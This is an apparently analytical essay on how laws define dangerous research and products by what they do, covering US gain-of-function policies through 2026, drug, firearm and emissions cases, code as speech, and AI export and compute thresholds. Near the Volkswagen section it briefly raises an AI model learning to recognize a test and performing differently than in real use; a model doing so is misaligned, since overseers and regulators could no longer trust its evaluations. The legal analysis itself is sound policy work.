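A pathogen's name can be a poor guide to its danger, though. The anthrax strain in a common livestock vaccine can barely cause disease, so regulators exempt it. More worryingly, a scientist might make an unlisted virus spread more easily, and the list would not cover the new version until officials added it. In 2021, regulators added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses, although the Covid-19 virus itself isn't on the list.

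In 2004, a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed a list of effects instead. The Fink report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, create resistance to useful drugs, make a germ more harmful, make it more contagious, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted other scientists to review these experiments first, mostly through the biosafety committees that universities already had, but didn't propose to ban any of them.

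### How American policy combined the two

The government adopted a version of Fink's list only after a scandal in 2011, when two teams with American funding produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person.

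In March 2012, the US government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" (DURC). The policy covered a project only if it involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and was likely to have one of seven effects, most of them similar to Fink's. Universities received their own instructions in September 2014 and had a year to set up reviews, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2014).

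The double test made classification easy for most laboratories, because a scientist whose germ was not among the 15 did not have to apply the second test. But the list contained no coronavirus. Officials dealt with that gap separately in October 2014 by pausing new funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS.

The pause ended in December 2017 with a new framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens." Klotz and Koblentz describe it as the result of six years of debate over the H5N1 experiments. The framework covered any pathogen that scientists had enhanced and that was both "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent," as quoted by COGR, an association of research universities. It did not name specific pathogens. Natural strains and strains from disease surveillance or vaccine production did not count as enhanced.

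Covid-19 exposed a problem with rules that cover only highly virulent germs. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that a federal advisory board wanted to extend reviews beyond germs with a high fatality rate, because Covid killed a small share of those infected but spread so easily that it devastated the world.

The policy of May 2024 merged the earlier ones and sorted research into two categories. Category 1 kept the double test but expanded the list of agents to include all the select agents and other high-risk germs, and the list of effects to nine. Category 2 covered work that might make pathogens with pandemic potential more dangerous, and it required only that the pathogens would probably cause moderate to severe disease. The drafters avoided the popular term "gain of function," which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described as somewhat vague. They also published guidance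 with examples, including a section on experiments "not typically subject" to Category 2 review.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Universities were less happy, and COGR warned that the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments that need review.

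### What "reasonably anticipated" asks of a scientist

The 2012, 2017 and 2024 rules depended on whether someone could have "reasonably anticipated" a dangerous result. Congress used the same phrase in a 2022 law on research with enhanced pathogens, and the U.S. Government cited that law as part of the legal basis for its 2024 policy. But in January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the health department had no standard for what the phrase meant.

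Under the 2024 policy, a result is reasonably anticipated if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood." They need not be confident that it will happen, but the phrase excludes results they would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely." Because the test is what experts in the field would expect, a scientist who honestly expected nothing dangerous can still be wrong, much as a driver who believes he is being careful can still be negligent by the standards of other drivers.

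The definition gives no number for "non-trivial," and experts could reasonably choose very different ones. Suppose twenty laboratories each plan an experiment with a 5% chance of making a virus more contagious. Each might call that result unlikely, but if the experiments are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will produce it. A reviewer who sees only one application can easily miss the combined risk.

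Experts can disagree about whether a result was foreseeable even after it is known. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had unexpectedly made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals. The Fink report discussed the case at length, and the result clearly belongs on its list because the virus defeated a vaccine. But two other virologists, Müllbacher and Lobigs, soon published *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001). If they were right, a rule based on reasonable anticipation should have covered an experiment that surprised the researchers who did it.

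### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that directed officials to replace the policy and brought back the older term "gain-of-function." The order's definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research," quoted by the University of Maine, covers work that could cause disease by making a germ or toxin more harmful or easier to spread.

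The order added a list of seven outcomes and covered research that would "seek or achieve" one of them. This wording did not mention predicted results, so a project counted if the scientist wanted the dangerous result or had already produced it, but a project with a large risk of an unwanted result did not clearly count. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts still thought the order was too broad and feared it would stop useful, low-risk studies. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that nobody yet knew whether the earlier distinctions would remain.

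Institutions had to apply the definition immediately. On May 7, NIH's *Implementation Update* replaced the 2024 definitions with those in the order and told grant holders to look for dangerous projects in their own work. They had until June 30 to finish, according to Elliott (2025).

The permanent replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It restores a form of forecast by also covering research that has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes. It also bans federal funding for such research, whereas earlier policies mostly required a review. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research.

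| Rule | Germs covered | Required link to a dangerous result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 named agents and toxins | "Reasonably anticipated" | Review and a plan to reduce risk |
| 2017 framework | "Likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" pathogens, once enhanced | "Reasonably anticipated" | Review by the health department before funding |
| 2024 policy | Select agents and other high-risk germs; pathogens with pandemic potential | "Reasonably anticipated" | Review, at a higher level for Category 2 |
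| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease | "Seek or achieve" | Funding suspended or ended |
| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | "Seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" | Funding banned |

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but the new policy drops the list of 15 agents. It calls this a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach." Its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, which would cover bread mold. The main limit is that the research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

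The drafters kept the 2024 explanation of "reasonably anticipated" almost word for word but used it to explain a different phrase, "has the potential." They did not define "substantial risk," although a project above that level loses all federal funding. They also did not define "could potentially result in," the test for whether a less risky project goes to independent review. A scientist therefore has to use two undefined levels of probability to decide which projects are banned, which need review and which need neither.

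A team studying why tuberculosis treatment fails, for example, may end up with bacteria that resist a useful drug, and drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes. But tuberculosis spreads slowly, and doctors can usually treat it, so it isn't obvious that such a strain would have large consequences for society. About half of the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 involved tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The policy also tells reviewers to weigh the benefits for new medicines, which makes their decision even harder for a scientist to predict.

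The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard." Lipsitch, who was less satisfied than he had been in 2024, said the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's broad categories. The wording supports the society's complaint better than it supports the department's claim, because a single standard is easier to find but still hard to apply if its threshold is undefined.

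Guidance from the funding agencies could still fill the gaps. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to publish it, a deadline that passed in mid-November. It said that projects already flagged would stay paused until then. The policy itself gives 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still listed no NIH guidance and told researchers to keep watching for it.

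### The Dutch export case

Fouchier's team had already done its H5N1 experiment when the Dutch government acted, so the government did not have to predict the result. It relied on export law. The European control list includes dangerous bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them, so officials decided that Fouchier needed a license to send his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. He applied under protest and received the license in April 2012. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court to establish that he had never needed one.

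The medical center relied on two exemptions, one for information already in the public domain and one for basic scientific research. European law defines basic research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective." In September 2013, a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It read the exemptions narrowly because the law is meant to prevent the spread of weapons, and it found that the study had a practical aim. It also found that the paper went beyond what other scientists had published.

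Under this reading, the more convincingly researchers explain a study's practical benefits, the weaker their claim to the exemption becomes. Supporters of the H5N1 work, for example, defended it by saying that it would help health officials recognize dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. A scientist who did the same work only out of curiosity would have a stronger claim, although the paper would be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

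In 2015, an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the paper had needed a license. By then people had known for years what the virus could do, but the courts had still not settled whether the rule applied, because the exemption depended on the purpose of the research.

### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, Boston University researchers reported an experiment with a hybrid Covid-19 virus that combined the original strain with the spike protein of Omicron, a later and milder variant. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, which were an unusually vulnerable breed, and newspapers reported that the university had created a deadly new strain. NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission first, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

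The university replied that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain, which had killed all the mice. But it was also much more lethal than its other parent, Omicron, which had killed none. The 2017 framework did not specify which comparison counted, and a rule about "enhanced" viruses needs to.

The researchers could reasonably have argued that they expected no enhancement, because a spike protein from a milder variant might well have made the original strain milder. Someone who used Omicron, the strain then spreading among people, as the baseline would have made a different forecast about the same experiment.

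Funding was the other point in dispute. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reported that university officials said the federal rules did not apply to the study because the government had not paid for it. The researchers' paper had acknowledged NIH grants, but the university said the grants had only helped develop tools used in the study. A rule tied to funding needs a way to decide how much of an experiment the government must pay for before it applies.

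The 2026 policy partly addresses this. Any institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Every year, it must also report risky projects funded from other sources to its main federal funder. The policy still doesn't set a baseline for comparing a modified virus with its parents.

### Can a gene sequence replace the forecast?

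Regulators would have an easier job if they could tell how dangerous a virus is from its genetic code. A machine can read a gene sequence, and two laboratories will normally get the same result, just as two engineers will agree on the length of an encryption key. The government asked the National Research Council whether it could identify select agents by their gene sequences.

The council's committee concluded in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) that nobody could reliably predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous, or would be able to in the foreseeable future. An organism's ability to cause disease or spread depends on many genes acting together and on the host. The committee did think software could determine whether a new sequence belonged to a listed agent by comparing it with known sequences. This would settle disputes about which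 sequences the list covers, but it would not detect a dangerous organism unlike any on the list.

Newer work has weakened the finding without overturning it. In 2025, the National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that AI tools could design simple biological products such as toxins but could not yet design a new virus. Later that year, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. The models had clearly learned something about how sequence relates to function, but the team still had to test the designs to find out which ones worked. Predicting how a virus will behave in people is much harder.

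Sequence comparison can miss redesigned toxins. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led from Microsoft, used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer, and DNA suppliers' screening software missed many of the new versions. After the suppliers updated their software, it caught most of them. Still, a supplier can screen every order without asking what the customer expects to happen. Under NIH guidance from November 2026, grant holders will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers by July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School.

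The 2026 policy generally doesn't cover purely computational research, even if a scientist uses software to design a new form of a germ. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the germ. The drafters could draw this line because a design on a computer can't infect anybody. The line would be less useful for exploits, since a finished exploit is already dangerous when it exists only on a computer.

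### Who makes the forecast, and what a wrong one costs

The project's lead scientist makes the first forecast and confirms it in writing. If the work might meet either definition, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits. The funding agency then checks the conclusion and sends possible cases to a single independent body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, law enforcement and cybersecurity.

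Review by a panel is a sensible way to apply a test that depends on what experts expect. A panel can question the scientist and require changes before an experiment starts, while a court would have to hear paid witnesses for each side, probably years later. The list of dangerous results is also public, so applicants know what reviewers are looking for. The engineers who received Anthropic's is-informed letter in June 2026 had no comparable description of what their models had done wrong.

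The first step is the weak point because a scientist who reports a possible problem faces months of review and perhaps a ban, while one who reports none may never hear from the independent body. That body may audit up to 25% of negative answers each year, but the policy does not require any audits. Even honest scientists are likely to underestimate the danger of work they know well and want to do.

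If an experiment produces a dangerous result that nobody predicted, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to "recognize and report" such a result can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. This gives scientists a good reason to watch their results closely, but the new virus is already in the laboratory when they notice it.

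A university can still face serious penalties. Institutions must accept that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them, so the False Claims Act can apply. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from those who obtain money by deception. Lying to the government is also a crime. But the policy does not make the experiment itself a crime. Prosecutors would have to use other laws, such as those on unregistered select agents or biological weapons, and the main weapons offense depends on what the person meant to do with the germ.

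A private company that takes no federal money could therefore do the banned research without breaking the policy, though doing so might hurt its chances of getting federal funding later. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping such work everywhere in the United States would require new legislation. Congress would then have to decide whether "substantial risk" is a clear enough standard for a crime punishable by prison.

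## When do courts enforce a definition based on what a thing does?

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down as too vague part of a sentencing law that added years in prison for people with past convictions for crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine how people ordinarily commit that crime and estimate how dangerous that version was, rather than look at what the person had done. Justice Antonin Scalia had no objection, however, to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct".

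On that reasoning, a criminal version of the 2026 biology policy would have a fair chance in court, because its reviewers look at a particular planned experiment. A rule about AI might be upheld or struck down, depending on what a judge had to decide. A judge can decide whether a named model broke into named programs under recorded conditions. But if the rule depended on how dangerous the model was in ordinary use, the judge would first have to imagine that ordinary use, as in *Johnson*.

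### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The vagueness doctrine comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A law must give ordinary people fair notice, meaning a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits. It must also give police, officials and juries explicit standards, to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982) is the leading case on how strictly judges apply these demands. Judges are more lenient with economic rules because they expect businesses to read the rules in advance and ask the regulator about anything unclear. They are also more lenient with civil rules than with criminal ones because the consequences of an unclear rule are less severe. Requiring proof that the defendant acted knowingly can also help an unclear law survive. Judges are strictest with laws that threaten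 free speech.

American export controls carry both civil and criminal penalties. The Commerce Department can fine a company for an honest mistake, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Because the same definition applies to both, drafters would be wise to write it to meet the stricter test for criminal penalties.

A company that sues before anyone has enforced a rule against it faces a harder task. *Hoffman Estates* required the company to show that the rule was unclear in all its applications. *Johnson* loosened this requirement, holding that a few obvious cases do not save a hopelessly unclear law. But a developer whose product plainly falls within a definition still can't expect to win by showing that the definition is unclear when applied to someone else.

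European Union law has a similar principle, legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee how they apply. European judges also expect more of professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings EU judges follow closely on criminal penalties, upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products such as vitamin C that French law reserved for pharmacists. The law defined medicines partly by function, and French courts had disagreed about vitamin C, but the manager could have taken legal advice. In 2014, the EU's own Court of Justice read a functional definition more narrowly, holding that synthetic cannabis substitutes were not medicines merely because they "modify" how the body works.

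### Pipes, clips and scales

The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a license to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewelry and smoking accessories, asked which of its goods needed a license. The village's attorney told the owner to clear one section of the store "for his protection". By the shop's account, the section included key chains, earrings and glove stretchers. Flipside sued, arguing that the rule was unconstitutionally vague. An appeals court agreed, partly because it thought "designed for use" left unclear whether the manufacturer's or the shopkeeper's intentions counted.

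The Supreme Court upheld the rule, interpreting "designed for use" to mean the features a manufacturer gives a product, regardless of what the shopkeeper or customer intends. That clearly covered roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette. The local police chief testified that he had never seen anyone use one for anything else. "Marketed for use" covered deliberate displays, such as Flipside's pipes beside a book called *The Pleasures of Cocaine*. The justices acknowledged that village officials were confused about some items but left those items for later guidelines and prosecutions.

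A court can therefore uphold a rule that clearly covers some cases, even if it is uncertain whether the rule covers others. For AI, a clear case might be a model that a company has trained and advertised for breaking into other people's computers. A general coding model is a less clear case, more like the scales and mirrors that Flipside also sold.

In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a federal ban on selling items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. Lana Acty, whose Iowa business sold "Coke Kits", pipes and powders for diluting drugs, argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's own intentions. The Court held that the phrase refers to how customers in general are likely to use an item. It also rejected her claim that the law was too vague, partly because Congress had listed 15 banned items and eight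 factors for judging others.

The statute did not specify what a seller had to know, so the justices required prosecutors to prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use the goods with drugs. Prosecutors did not have to prove that she wanted this, because a shopkeeper mostly wants to make a sale and may not care how the goods are used. The Court warned that scales, razor blades and mirrors might raise more serious problems, but it didn't have to resolve them because Acty's business clearly catered to drug users.

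A knowledge test would work for AI developers for the same reason, because few of them want their customers to attack hospitals. The Court's measure of likely use would work less well. Most people who use a coding model are writing or repairing ordinary software, so a rule based on customers' main use would exempt the model however good it was at writing exploits. A government that wants to control the model has to look at what it can do, and the paraphernalia cases offer little guidance on a product that can do so many things.

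### Drugs defined by resemblance

In the 1980s, underground chemists could evade the list of banned drugs by slightly changing a molecule. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on "analogues". It covers a substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug and whose effect on the nervous system is also substantially similar or greater. The effect requirement can also be met if the seller claims the substance has such an effect or intends it to. The law applies only if someone intends people to consume the substance.

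Stephen McFadden sold white powders called "bath salts" to a video store in Virginia, under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up". He compared them to cocaine, but some of his labels said "not for human consumption". At his trial, he said he hadn't known they were legally controlled drugs. The jury convicted him after the judge said, in effect, that it could do so if he knew he was selling a substance with drug-like effects and intended people to consume it.

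In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove McFadden knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could show either that he knew the powder was controlled, even if he didn't know what was in it, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the law. The justices sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the faulty jury instruction had affected the verdict. They added that the knowledge requirement would reduce any vagueness in the statute.

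A knowledge requirement protects people who make innocent mistakes, but it doesn't settle how similar two substances must be to count as "substantially similar". The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief supporting the defendant, argued that appeals courts used markedly different tests of structural similarity because scientists had not agreed on one. A rule for AI models "substantially as capable" as one already controlled would have the same weakness, because a developer might know all of its model's test scores and still have to guess whether the rule covered it.

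Congress has since chosen a more mechanical definition for drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the government controlled these drugs before 2018 only if they counted as analogues. A temporary order then covered a class of them defined by specific features of their chemical structure, and Congress made the class permanent in July 2025. The class includes thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. Critics say the definition covers some inactive substances and misses dangerous opioids with unrelated structures.

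A 2019 bill that did not pass would have defined a class of drugs by how they act on the body's opioid receptors, which is closer to what makes them dangerous than their molecular structure is. The structural definition appeals to prosecutors because a chemist can use it to classify a seized powder without determining its effects on people.

### The bump stock and the single function of the trigger

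Precise wording can also fail by letting through a product that does nearly the same thing as a regulated one. Since 1934, federal law has defined a machine gun as a weapon that can fire several shots "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger", without the shooter reloading by hand. A semiautomatic rifle falls outside the definition because the shooter has to pull the trigger again for each shot.

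A bump stock replaces the back part of a semiautomatic rifle and lets the rest slide back and forth. The recoil from each shot pushes the rifle backward, away from the shooter's finger, and the trigger resets. The shooter's other hand keeps pushing the rifle forward, which bumps the trigger into the finger and fires the next shot. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor, a rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with 700 to 950 for the army's M16 on automatic. An ordinary shooter using a semiautomatic rifle without a bump stock fires about 60.

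The federal firearms agency ruled more than ten times that bump stocks did not turn rifles into machine guns. It reversed itself after a gunman used them to kill 58 people at a Las Vegas music festival in 2017, and told owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in within 90 days. Michael Cargill handed in two and sued.

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock is not a machinegun. They reasoned that each shot comes from a separate "function of the trigger", because the trigger resets between shots, and that the firing isn't automatic, because the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward. Justice Samuel Alito agreed, although he thought the Congress that wrote the law would have seen no material difference between such a rifle and a machinegun. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the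 rifle is a machinegun just as a bird that walks, swims and quacks like a duck is a duck.

*Cargill* was a dispute about what the statute meant, and nobody had to show that the statute was unconstitutionally vague. In 1934, its drafters described how guns fired rapidly at the time, and an inventor later found another way. A rule covering any AI model able to write a working exploit "from a single prompt" would be just as easy to avoid, because the developer could add a button that the user had to press between steps.

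The majority pointed out that Congress could have used the rate of fire instead. That would have covered the bump stock but required more drafting than the justices suggested. A professional can fire an unmodified rifle three times as fast as an ordinary shooter, and some people can imitate a bump stock with a belt loop. A limit on the rate of fire would therefore have to specify who is firing, much as a limit on a model's hacking ability would have to specify the scaffold and the human help.

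### A test for cars and a ban on cheating

Vehicle-emissions law avoids many of these problems by combining a fixed test with a rule against gaming it. In the main American test, a car runs on rollers through a set 1,372-second schedule of city driving while instruments analyze its exhaust. The result must stay below a numerical limit, which for the Volkswagen Jetta diesel was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*. A manufacturer can run the same test before it sells any cars.

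Carmakers know the emissions test in advance, so they could build a car that is clean only in the laboratory. The law therefore also bans "defeat devices". The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* (1999) defines these as controls that make the emissions system less effective under conditions a driver could reasonably expect to encounter in normal use. It makes exceptions, for example where the test already includes those conditions or where the car needs the control to prevent damage or an accident.

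"Normal use" is a loose phrase, but that matters less here than it would in a rule that stood alone. The numerical limit determines whether a car is clean enough, and the ban concerns whether the car's controls work as well outside the test as in it. The EPA may test a suspicious design under other driving conditions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the manufacturer of such a design had to convince the EPA that it did not unnecessarily weaken the controls in normal driving.

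Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The official test missed this for years, and regulators uncovered the software only after independent researchers analyzed the cars' emissions, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reported.

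Regulators were able to enforce the definition once they had the evidence. Volkswagen admitted what the software did, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The EPA began screening for defeat devices in its routine checks.

The exception for protecting the engine has caused more argument, especially in Europe, where the law has a similar exception. Volkswagen's repair for some European cars reduced the exhaust controls when the air was colder than 15°C or warmer than 33°C. The company argued that this protected the engine. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exception could not cover a reduction that had to operate for most of the year, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

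An AI law could copy the combination by publishing a test and banning developers from making a model perform worse on it than in real use. This law would be harder to apply, because inspectors know much less about how an attacker would use a model than about how people drive. A model may also learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software themselves.

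### Rulings before and after the fact

Flipside's owner could have asked the village for a formal interpretation of its rule, and the Supreme Court counted this in the village's favor. Exporters can similarly ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an official classification. But the makers of bump stocks also had official rulings, and these stopped protecting their customers when the agency that issued them reversed its position. A ruling is much more useful if the agency has to honor it for a stated period.

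Courts are less willing to enforce decisions that an exporter could not have known about. Doli Pulungan tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia without a license, and prosecutors relied on a State Department decision that the scopes were military items. The department had never published the decision and would not explain it. In 2009, a federal appeals court in Chicago reversed his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew he needed a license. The court also compared the secret designation to the tactics of totalitarian governments.

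An appeals court in Boston ruled similarly in 2013 in the case of Zhen Zhou Wu, who had sent military electronics to China. It rejected his argument that the munitions list was too vague, even though the list defined items by the purpose they were designed for. But it threw out two convictions because the trial judge had told jurors to accept the State Department's classification, which officials had made after the shipments. A prosecutor who charged an AI developer would probably have to prove to a jury that the model met the definition, so jurors with no training in computer security would have to understand the test results.

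A developer that wants to contest a classification before any prosecution has fewer options than Cargill had. He sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies, but Congress has exempted most export control decisions from that law. Cremean also expects courts to uphold such decisions. Developers can still bring constitutional claims, and those based on free speech may be the most promising.

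### When code counts as speech

In the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program he had written. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him in 1999, by two votes to one. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can express ideas. It also held that requiring the author to get permission first was unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion and no firm deadline, and because courts could not properly review their decisions. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it binds no court, though lawyers still cite it. The government relaxed its rules before the court issued a new decision.

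Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said the government could regulate what code does if the rule served an important interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the license requirement met that test, because the rules had changed by then.

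A year later, a New York appeals court applied similar reasoning to a program called DeCSS, which removes the copy protection from DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech but still upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. DeCSS defeats a technical protection, so the ruling is probably the closest precedent for a control on exploits.

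The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker than the case for any of these programs. A programmer can read Bernstein's code and learn how it works, but a reader can learn very little from billions of numbers until a computer runs them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them has a better argument, and the accompanying paper is plainly speech.

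The law on what models write is less settled. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects model output, partly because users have a right to receive information. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A license requirement for explanations of software flaws would be easier to challenge in court than one for finished exploits, because such an explanation looks much like a page from a textbook.

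Even a partly successful speech claim would matter, because under *Hoffman Estates* a law that threatens speech must be clearer than one that doesn't. Facing such a claim, the government would have struggled to describe the June 2026 order against Anthropic as a control on exploits alone, because the order cut foreign users off from everything the two models could write, including recipes and history essays.

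## What do AI laws count: computing power, capability or harm?

Legislators have tried three kinds of trigger for bringing a model or company under an AI law: the computing power used in training, what the model can do, and the harm it might cause. The laws now in force usually combine these, using a numerical threshold to pick out the companies and less precise terms about capability or harm to describe what those companies must examine. Legislators have mostly avoided asking courts to decide whether an AI model can write exploits.

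### The export entry that counted operations

The rule that relied most purely on computing power was 4E091, an American export-control entry for model weights that was never enforced. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, and it covered only closed models, those whose weights are unpublished. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the threshold in January 2025 was roughly double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models, so the entry applied to no existing model.

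The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, because research shows that models of the same design generally do better with more of it. Developers also set a compute budget before training begins, so a company would know it was about to build a controlled model months before anyone could test it. The Bureau set the threshold no lower than 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world. It promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

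The entry included instructions for counting operations. In the Bureau's simplified example, each parameter needs two operations per piece of training data as the data pass forward through the model, and four more as the program works backward to adjust the weights. The total is therefore six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion pieces of text would take 9 × 10^25 operations and fall outside the entry. With 35 trillion pieces, it would take 1.05 × 10^26, and the developer would need a license to send the weights abroad.

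Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, makes counting harder because it can pass much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. Under the Bureau's rule, if more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. A small model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore exceed the threshold if its data came from a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25, although neither model would have exceeded it alone. But a company that had copied a competitor's outputs through an online service would have had to guess how many operations the competitor's model took to train.

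The Bureau did not control open models because it judged that, for now, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. This exemption made capability part of the definition again. The cutoff depended on the number of operations needed to train a model "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", as the best open model. The entry did not specify the benchmarks, and a developer could claim the exemption only by relying on official guidance or asking the Bureau for a ruling.

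The rule also contained small numerical mistakes. Its introduction allowed someone to add 2 × 10^25 operations of training to an open model before the result became controlled, while the entry itself allowed 2.5 × 10^25. An advantage of numerical limits is that a lawyer can spot this kind of mistake quickly.

The larger limitation was that 4E091 covered only model weights. The Bureau placed no new restriction on access through online services, so a foreign customer could have asked a controlled model for exploits as long as no one exported the weights.

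The rule that repealed the entry on November 19, 2026, still counts computing power, but it does so in chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will supply more than a set amount of processing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

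### Capability wording in two executive orders

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) came closer to naming the ability that worries governments. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or "could be easily modified" to do so. One example was enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many different targets.

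Under the order, a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses, which settled a question testers often dispute. But the order gave no measure for "high levels of performance", "powerful" or "easily". It also did not specify whose effort counted, though a change that takes a leading laboratory an afternoon might take a criminal group a year. The parameter minimum would also have excluded a small model built only to attack software.

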